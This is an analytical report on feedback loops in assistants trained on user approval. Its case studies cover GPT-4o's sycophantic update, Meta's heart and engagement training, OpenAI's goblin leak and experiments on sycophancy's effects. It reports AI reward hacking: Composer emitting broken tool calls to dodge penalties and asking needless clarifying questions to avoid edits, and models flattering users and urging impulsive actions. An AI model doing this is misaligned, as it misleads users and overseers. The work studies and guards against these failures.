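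A small dataset can also have a large effect because it comes late in training. Tencent's model trained on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of code before it trained on the 50,000 examples from users. If each example averaged 200 tokens, they added only 0.002% to the total. Yet the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over the five months in which Tencent developed the method.

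Fixed data do slow the loop in other ways. Prompts and ratings from last year don't reflect how people have changed since. Delay also gives drift fewer rounds to build up, although delay alone doesn't change where the process ends up. In the praise example, most of the change took three rounds, which would take nine months for a developer that retrains every quarter. With a five-hour cycle, three rounds would take 15 hours, but people's tastes would hardly change in that time, so the speed of human change would become the limit.

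Assistants can influence training data even when a developer never trains on live feedback. Jin and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, they kept the users' messages and had Meta's Llama model write new answers. But everything those users wrote after their first message was a reaction to ChatGPT. After the fifth turn, 83% of their messages gave feedback on the last answer to try to get a better one. ChatGPT had influenced what people wrote, and a fixed dataset carried that influence into another company's model. Training didn't reward either model for this influence, so it is an example of unrewarded drift.

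A developer can also fit a reward model to users' choices once and then use it in training for months. This later training counts as offline because no user takes part in it, but the reward model still gives higher scores to whatever users approved of when the developer collected their choices.

Paid annotators can also restore the feedback loop. Suppose they use assistants too, and their taste for praise moves half as far as users' taste, to 1 + 0.25θ. If users supply 20% of the evidence and annotators 80%, praise levels off at 1/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), or about 1.43. In this invented case, annotators contribute twice as much to the drift as users do because the developer relies on them more.

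### OpenAI's use of "user signals"

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as distinct from evaluations by professionals.

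*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a longer version of the article, which describes how OpenAI used such signals for GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Even one million comparisons a day would give OpenAI 30 million a month, so user feedback is unlikely to have been a negligible source of training data for this model.

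According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions that had trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests. These versions did far better than OpenAI expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. ChatGPT's daily active users also increased, which one of the people called a "wow" bump.

A choice between two answers measures immediate approval, so LUPO could reward gaming without rewarding lasting change in users. But the article also describes a slower process, in which OpenAI tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards, and the model's success with users led engineers to keep relying on the same signals for later updates. This process was an outer loop run by people, because the engineers were choosing a reward signal partly by its results over time.

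This is better evidence of an outer loop at a leading developer than anything in the simulations, but the account relies on unnamed employees. Daily use can also rise because of publicity, new features or answers that people like, without the assistant having changed anyone. A few decisions by engineers also provide only weak selection.

Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said the company balances it with expert review, safety systems and testing. Altman's memo cited a good LM Arena ranking as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets the memo as a push for engagement even if it increases sycophancy. That goes further than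 the memo's quoted words, and the Journal reports that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the approach's worst effects.

The memo also called for more personalisation. If OpenAI trains on users' choices between personalised answers, averaging over users won't stop the model from learning to use their profiles to win approval.

### What the money rewards

OpenAI has said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in its feedback. These commitments would rule out the crudest form of engagement training, but not other incentives to change users.

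A flat subscription gives a company a reason to retain subscribers but little reason to want longer conversations. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages that cost one cent each to answer. The company keeps $17. If the subscriber sends 400 messages, it keeps $16. But if the extra use comes with a habit that raises the monthly chance of renewal from 90% to 91%, the expected subscription lasts 11.1 months instead of 10, and the company keeps about $178 in total instead of $170. A company can pursue this kind of retention while keeping its promise about time spent.

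Whether that is a problem depends on why people stay. They may renew because the assistant solves their problems, or because they have lost confidence in solving problems without it. The revenue is the same in both cases. A long-term satisfaction target would penalize an assistant that people come to regret using, but not one that has changed their standards so that they no longer regret it, as in the example of Alice and the junk food.

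Advertising pays for volume more directly. If an advertisement earns 1.5 cents per message and each message costs one cent, the company makes $1.50 from 300 messages and $2 from 400. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that the December 2025 memo put OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT on hold. The company began testing advertisements with some American users in early 2026. Advertising revenue would affect training only if managers chose models or reward signals partly by how much use they produced, and advertising gives managers a stronger reason to do that.

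Business customers give developers an incentive to avoid flattery. A company that buys a coding assistant can check whether the software works, and the manager who pays for it is often not the person it might flatter. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, and described Anthropic's Claude Code as a leading tool for developers. OpenAI was also competing for business customers during the code red, according to Fortune (2025).

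Revenue from businesses therefore rewards usefulness more reliably than revenue from consumers does. It does not protect against unrewarded drift, because programmers may still lose skills or check code less carefully. It also does little for people who use the company's consumer product, unless the company trains both products on the same signals.

Developers have also widened their access to consumer data. Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer conversations by default, but its filing now describes an opt-out. This change matters because many people never change default settings. Users who do opt out are missing from the training data, which could cause a covariate shift if they tend to be warier of the assistant than those who stay.

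### Research proposals for learning from live use

Researchers also argue for technical reasons that models should learn more from users. Jin and colleagues think that high-quality human data are running out and that annotators' judgements in artificial settings don't match what real people want over time. They list "preferences that adapt over time" as an advantage of live data. Carroll and colleagues consider this a danger, since the assistant itself may have changed those preferences.

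Jin and colleagues propose two methods, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. One looks for messages in which a user asks for something better. The model rewrites its previous answer in light of the complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. The other method needs no complaint. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using a "persona", a short text that summarises the user's preferences in past conversations. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Both methods increase the quantity

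log[π(y⁺|x,p) / π₀(y⁺|x,p)] − log[π(y⁻|x,p) / π₀(y⁻|x,p)].

Here x is the conversation so far, p is the persona, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The persona appears in every term, so the model learns which answers suit which descriptions of people.

The methods worked well by the researchers' measures. An automated judge estimated whether a user would prefer a model's answer to ChatGPT's original. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 54.9% after it was trained on rewrites and given the persona. Ten human participants preferred the trained models' answers to Llama's in 72.6% and 74% of cases. These comparisons don't show whether the preferred answers were more useful or more flattering.

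The messages users wrote in WildChat are somewhat reassuring. Only 1.25% were praise, while 26.5% gave feedback and asked for another attempt. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious and formal tone, and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. A user who complains that an answer needs more statistics is asking for something specific, and flattery is unlikely to satisfy them. Learning from corrections may therefore be safer than learning from ratings, though Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

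The experiments couldn't have revealed a self-induced shift, because they used completed WildChat conversations and none of the users had talked to the trained models. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from an online loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. The model's behaviour would then affect its next batch of data.

*Online Experiential Learning* runs such a loop without people. The model plays a text game and writes notes on what it has learned. A frozen copy of the model, given the notes, then acts as teacher, and the model is trained to imitate it without the notes. The cycle repeats with the improved model. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters improved over successive rounds at two games, one about crossing a frozen lake and the other about pushing boxes. The only reward signal was the game's text.

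The frozen lake task has no users who could come to expect praise, so the results don't show how people would respond. Because the method's notes are in plain language, a developer could check them for lessons such as "agree with people who sound upset" if an assistant learned from users in this way. A model might still write such a lesson in harmless-sounding terms, which is how the models in the scratchpad experiment by Williams and colleagues justified their advice.

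Tencent's *Echo* comes closest to an online loop with real people. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent, who each triggered an average of 273 requests for suggestions a day. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever is then between those two blocks as the right answer. It doesn't use rating buttons. Another model trims the answer to a suitable length, and the system trains the code-completion model to produce it.

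Because programmers need their code to work, the final text is harder to game than a thumbs-up. The paper goes further and calls its production measures "un-gamifiable". But acceptance could also have risen because programmers grew used to the tool and checked its suggestions less. The main comparison can't rule this out because it is between different months rather than randomly assigned groups. The share of code that came from the AI rose much less than acceptance, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance also rose among users outside Tencent, from 25% to 37.6%, which suggests the model improved in ways that weren't specific to Tencent's staff.

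The right answers also come partly from the model, because when a programmer accepts a suggestion and leaves it unchanged, the final code is the model's own text. Over a third of the code comes from the AI, so the next model could learn partly from its predecessor's coding patterns, which the programmers had approved but might not have chosen themselves.

### Practical obstacles

Developers who want to train on live use face several ordinary engineering problems, which currently also limit self-induced shift. The best documented is noise. When Jin and colleagues trained on unfiltered rewrites, scores rose by only 2.5 points on their user-based test and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filter used reward models to discard low-quality conversations and rewrites that were worse than the original answer, so the choice of feedback depended on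 judgements from outside the conversation.

Filtering can itself introduce bias. Tencent's team reduced the weight of code that a language model predicted poorly, reasoning that such code often reflects personal quirks. This removes a lot of noise, but it also gives programmers with unusual styles less influence on the next model. If that model's suggestions then lead them to write more conventional code, later data will look cleaner and the model will appear more accurate. This resembles the news recommender whose readers become easier to predict, although here the effect would be a byproduct of cleaning the data.

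Privacy restricts what developers can collect. Tencent's team says that live coding sessions must be rigorously anonymised to protect users and proprietary code. Anonymising data also makes it harder to follow one person over time, so a developer that protects privacy well may be less able to notice its assistant changing people.

Frequent training on new experience can also erode a model's older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Microsoft's team reports that its method reduces this compared with training on text from another model. Harm to users is harder to test for than lost abilities. OpenAI runs safety checks and then a small A/B test before launching an update, but it still released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer that updates every few hours has much less time for either kind of check.

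Writing 64 answers to every request takes a lot of computing power, and Tencent's team limited its study of larger datasets to one programming language because it lacked the hardware. But the interactions are nearly free to collect. CodeBuddy handled about 2.7 million requests a day, 273 from each of 10,000 people, so the 50,000 examples in its main dataset equal less than 2% of one day's traffic. With expert annotation, developers have to pay for every example, which gives them a lasting reason to solve the other problems.

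## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user signals

Developers rarely disclose how much of their training depends on users, but OpenAI, Cursor and Meta have each reported that a model rewarded for pleasing users learned something unwanted from their reactions. OpenAI also traced a model's odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward that didn't come from users.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

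On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including some that involved user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

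An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.05 less reward than a plain one, and each of three changes adds 0.02 to the flattering answer's reward. With any one change, flattery still earns 0.03 less and training discourages it, but with all three it earns 0.01 more and training starts to encourage it.

The updated model flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's offline evaluations and A/B tests had generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates, kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from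 a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it followed users' preference and released HH.

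Complaints began immediately. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after the release, and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours. The rollback restored a version from late March that was less sycophantic, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as too sycophantic as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

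This is good evidence that training over-rewarded immediate approval. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and HH's flattery would have worked just as well on a new user. The result on daily return is more interesting because it means OpenAI chose the model partly for its effect on users' later behaviour, which makes the launch decision one step of an outer loop. Still, people may have come back just because they liked the answers, and HH was live for only about four days, which left little time for changed users to affect later training data.

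The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Many of the conversations lasted for weeks or months. Case reports can't establish what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT, but they make it plausible that an assistant can change some people severely. They don't show that training rewarded the crises. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating.

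Later events look more like a feedback loop. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose friendlier personalities. If months of warm answers had made people want warmth, an earlier model had changed its users' preferences, and those preferences then influenced the product. But people who had always liked warmth would have made the same complaints, and nobody has published a comparison that could separate the two groups.

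### Cursor's Composer and Tab

Cursor trains Composer on signals from programmers at work, including whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the result. Because a cycle takes about five hours, the data are fully or almost fully on-policy.

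Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5 in which edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. They don't give the starting rates or the length of the test. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Besides emitting broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to do this when a suggestion was unlikely to be accepted. A flaw in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

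Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, with 1.5 to 2 hours between updates. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that online training produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer, as would be expected if the model had learned when not to make a suggestion. If Tab had been lowering its users' standards, the number of accepted suggestions would probably have risen as well.

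Both of Composer's tricks are immediate gaming. Neither worked by changing programmers, although Cursor hasn't published measurements that would show whether any did change. It is also unclear how much of Composer's later training has used the five-hour cycle. In April 2026 a user on Cursor's forum blamed constant retraining for a sudden drop in quality. Someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff replied in the thread, *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), that Composer 2 is not retrained every five hours and stays the same from day to day. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes the model's reinforcement learning as a close emulation of the real Cursor environment.

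### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward is a possible target, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report.

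Cursor also ran into reward hacking with Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so training on simulated tasks does not prevent reward hacking. GPT-4o's users exposed within days what OpenAI's offline evaluations had missed.

But the people in OpenAI's A/B test were real users too, and they preferred HH. User feedback first favored the flawed version, and users' public complaints later exposed the problem. One likely reason is that the ratings developers train on record whether someone likes one answer, while people complaining in public could compare many answers and see that the model flattered everyone.

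Jackson and colleagues also point out, correctly, that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is in doubt. For users to expose a trick, they have to notice that something is wrong, their reaction has to reach the developer, and the developer has to work out the cause. With Composer's broken tool calls, the second step failed because Cursor was discarding those examples before training. Cursor's own monitoring caught the clarifying questions.

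The forum thread shows how the third step can fail. The user was right that Composer had got worse, but according to the reply, the causes were a language bug, empty responses, a usage limit and a very long conversation. A developer that accepted the complaint as written would have looked for a change in the weights that hadn't happened.

Noticing a problem is the hardest step outside programming, and sometimes within it. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that nobody finds for six months earns the same reward as a sound one if the programmer keeps it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job or confront a parent may never learn how the alternative would have gone. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the assistant talked a user out of buying a festival pass, and that user had nothing to report. The argument is therefore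 strongest for code that visibly fails and weakest for personal advice, where gaming may earn the most reward.

Frequent updates can also hide a trend. Suppose each new version makes 1% fewer edits than the last. A test that compares each version only with its predecessor would probably pass them all. After 30 versions, or just over six days at one version every five hours, the editing rate would have fallen by 26%. To catch this, a developer would have to compare each version with a fixed older one, and Cursor doesn't disclose whether it does.

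### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published a fuller account than either company of what happens as a developer gives users' approval more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's answers as its signal of approval. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that collects more hearts will keep more users.

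They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts when Meta tested those chatbots on users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

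In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the results were as follows.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

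Han and colleagues emphasise the goodbyes as a hack, but these can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. If "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising its share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a change of tone. The researchers found the answers more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

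The researchers found the goodbyes and the cheerfulness by reading answers and running a sentiment classifier, a method they admit doesn't scale. A repeated "bye" is easy to spot, but slightly warmer answers to people asking about relationships are harder to detect because each one looks fine on its own, and these answers apparently earned most of the extra hearts.

This is another case of gaming immediate approval. The repeated goodbyes also work against engagement because they cut conversations short. A longer-term signal would penalise them, and Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention, engagement and trust. But such a signal could also start to reward changes in users.

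### Meta's engagement loop

Another team at Meta did optimise for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people use the characters) and its depth (how much they use them when they do). In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight generations released after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

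This is the closest published example of a deliberate outer loop, but it selects only weakly for lasting changes in users. Each test randomly assigned people to the old or new version, so earlier generations had influenced both groups in the same way. A version could gain from changing its users only if the change improved its results within the test week. Training for each generation also restarted from Meta's Llama 3.1, so mainly data and reward models carried over, rather than weights.

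Although the team's goal was engagement, its main reward came from trained annotators, not users' reactions. The team concluded that models predicting user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and not for an early clarifying question, even a useful one. A model trained on such ratings learns to prefer flattery and long answers. The team used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help select training examples.

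Even so, the twelfth generation failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and emoji use jumped. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. This supports part of Cursor's argument, because users' behaviour did reveal that the score was wrong. But it did so because the model had become less engaging, and it would not have exposed a model that had become more engaging in a harmful way.

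Their figures also contain a hint of distributional shift. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of static comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 57.2% from the October batch. Guessing would give 50%. After the model was retrained with the October data, it agreed with them on 72.1% of that batch. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic increased depth by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from older versions.

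Fresh data clearly mattered, and the model must have caused some of the change, because each model generation wrote half of every conversation. It is less clear whether the model also changed the users, because the accuracy figures come from annotators, not users, and new features such as image generation arrived over the same months. The researchers say they kept the annotation guidelines consistent, so new instructions are less likely to explain the drop.

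### OpenAI's goblins

The last case involves no user ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. The habit began to spread with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

The source was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful style in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI's researchers audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other.

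The other third of the goblin mentions came from responses to people who hadn't chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

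GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when the Nerdy personality was off. OpenAI has stated that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model. If so, the habit got into the new weights through the training data or through a reward signal that OpenAI hadn't yet removed. Starting from a freshly pretrained model therefore doesn't reliably erase what older models have learned.

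This is a documented case of self-induced distributional shift, since a model's output changed the data that trained its successor. It didn't require any user to change. The content was trivial, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the content. If a reward slightly favours agreeing with people in one setting, the agreement could spread to other settings and into later fine-tuning data in the same way, and it would be much harder to search for than the word "goblin".

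Nie and colleagues found a related route. They hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating the style of earlier turns in a conversation. In a deployed product, an older version of the model wrote many of those turns.

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model that exploited 2% of users showed no trace of it on standard tests. The goblin leak suggests that such targeting could be easier to notice in practice, because behaviour learned with one group can spread to everyone else. But a less distinctive habit would be easy to miss at one seventy-eighth of the rate.

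### How quickly developers noticed

| Case | First warning | Time until a correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers before launch, then public complaints | Two days for new instructions, four for the rollback | An earlier version that was also too flattering |
| Composer's questions | Monitoring of edit rates | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta's goodbyes | Researchers reading answers | Undisclosed | No full solution, only a lower weight on hearts |
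| Meta's twelfth generation | Reward-model scores and an A/B test | The next generation | Emoji use returned to more moderate levels |
| Goblins | Complaints about overfamiliarity | About four months until OpenAI retired Nerdy | More goblins in GPT-5.5 |

Visibility seems to have mattered more than harm. HH annoyed people as soon as they used it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The goblins were just as visible, but they were harmless and increased gradually, so the numbers didn't look alarming when OpenAI first measured them in November. By the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. As a stopgap, the company told its coding tool Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

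Restoring old weights took OpenAI about a day. Cleaning data takes longer because the developer has to know what to filter out. In the goblin case, that meant first working out which animals were part of the habit, and most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. A developer can exclude conversations with a withdrawn model by date, but it can't undo their effect on users, who will go on rating later models.

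These cases are public because someone noticed the behaviour and a company or its employees chose to describe it, so they probably overrepresent conspicuous problems. The problem that took longest to surface affected a small group of people. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. At the time, OpenAI was monitoring conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

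When OpenAI did look, after the release of GPT-5, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had affected, but it suggests how hard such effects are to detect. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, and OpenAI tested it on 100,000 people against 100,000 who kept the old one, it would expect 84 cases instead of 70, a difference barely larger than the standard error of about 12. With a million people in each group, OpenAI could detect the increase, but only if it was counting those cases.

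## How to measure whether an assistant changes its users and its later training data

OpenAI reported how many ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but gave no comparison with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. Studies of self-induced distributional shift need such a comparison, and they also need to trace any change in users into the feedback or text available for later training. The best studies so far each do only part of this.

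### Failed requests and narrower use

*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studied the logs of a deployed smartphone assistant. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took one exchange from each of about 14,000 American users in August 2021. Reviewers judged about 80% of the replies helpful, and the researchers then looked at when each person next used the assistant. They couldn't assign unhelpful replies at random, so they weighted the data to make the users who got helpful replies and those who got unhelpful ones similar in device, type of request and earlier activity.

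An unhelpful reply made people slower to return. The gap was largest after about 24 hours, when they were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned, and it was no longer significant after about a week. The effect is small, but it comes from a single bad reply. Weighting can't correct for differences that the logs don't record, such as whether someone was in a hurry.

Xiu and colleagues then followed 5,000 users for six months after a product launch to see how their requests changed. They measured perplexity, which is how hard a request is for a simple language model to predict. For a request with the N words w₁ to w_N, it is

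PP = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N).

A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word was as hard for the model as picking from ten equally likely words. "What is the weather" has a perplexity of 3.3, and "How fast is the wind going" has a perplexity of 15.6. New users' requests started with an average perplexity 30% higher than existing users' requests, and the gap gradually closed.

This could mean that people learned to make simpler requests, or that those with unusual requests gave up. New users who stayed active for most of the follow-up period averaged 7.5, and those who soon dropped out averaged 10.6. Suppose half of new users belong to each group and nobody changes how they speak. The average would start at 9.05 and fall to 7.5 when the second group leaves, a drop of 17%. Full convergence from a starting point 30% higher requires a drop of 23%, so departures alone could explain most of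 the convergence. Xiu and colleagues think both things happened but don't estimate how much each contributed. Tracking only the people who stayed would help separate the two effects.

People can also narrow what they ask an assistant to do without leaving it or changing how they speak to it. In interviews for *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), users often said they kept using a voice assistant but at least temporarily stopped giving it the tasks it had failed at. One participant had almost stopped using it to send text messages after it cut one short.

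All of these changes make an assistant look better in its own logs. The assistant Xiu and colleagues studied was nearly three times as likely to fail on high-perplexity requests as on low-perplexity ones, so its success rate would rise as the high-perplexity requests disappeared. Surveys of active users have a similar bias. By the researchers' formula, if 60% of all users are satisfied and the others are 30 percentage points less likely to return, 68% of surveyed users will be satisfied. With the 3.2-point gap they measured, the same formula gives only 60.8%. The bias is therefore serious only if the effects of bad experiences accumulate, which a study of single replies can't show.

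The assistant in these logs was also much more limited than current ones. People have less need to simplify their wording for ChatGPT or Claude, though they may still stop using them for a kind of task after a few failures.

### Sycophantic replies and people's judgement

Random assignment solves the problem of differing user mixes by making the groups alike at the start. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

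Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table compares the answers of those who talked to the sycophantic version with the other participants' answers.

| Question | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| How right were you in the conflict? | +1.03 | +25% |
| How willing are you to repair the relationship? | −0.49 | −10% |
| How good were the responses? | +0.46 | +9% |
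| How likely are you to use this model again for similar questions? | +0.61 | +13% |

The conversation changed what people thought about their own conflict, and they gave higher ratings to the version that told them they were right. In another experiment, which used invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the "human" reply more, but sycophancy affected their judgement of the conflict about equally in both groups. Labelling an answer as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from this effect.

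Some of the difference may come from the disapproving version, which could have made people less sure of themselves. The study had no neutral version to compare with, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The participants also answered immediately after the conversation, and those who said they would use the model again may not actually do so.

For later training data, the main gap is that participants rated only the model that had just agreed or disagreed with them. A high rating for agreement is gaming of the current feedback. To test whether sycophancy also changes future feedback, a study would need to bring both groups back later and have them rate the same new answers.

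### Trends in feedback from Claude users

Sharma and colleagues had far more data but no random assignment. They sampled over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated, evenly across months. Disempowerment potential rose most sharply around June 2025. Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common over the year, but disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the rise.

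Other changes in the mix of rated conversations might explain the rest. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, people have fewer simple failures to complain about. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model prevents 400 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though no user has changed. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person came to trust Claude more over time.

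The ratings also depended on whether people recognised the harm. Conversations received more approval than average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much less when the user had acted against their own values, often because the user had expressed regret. Training on these ratings would tend to discourage harm that users regret and encourage harm that they don't notice. The ratings are limited evidence, though, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

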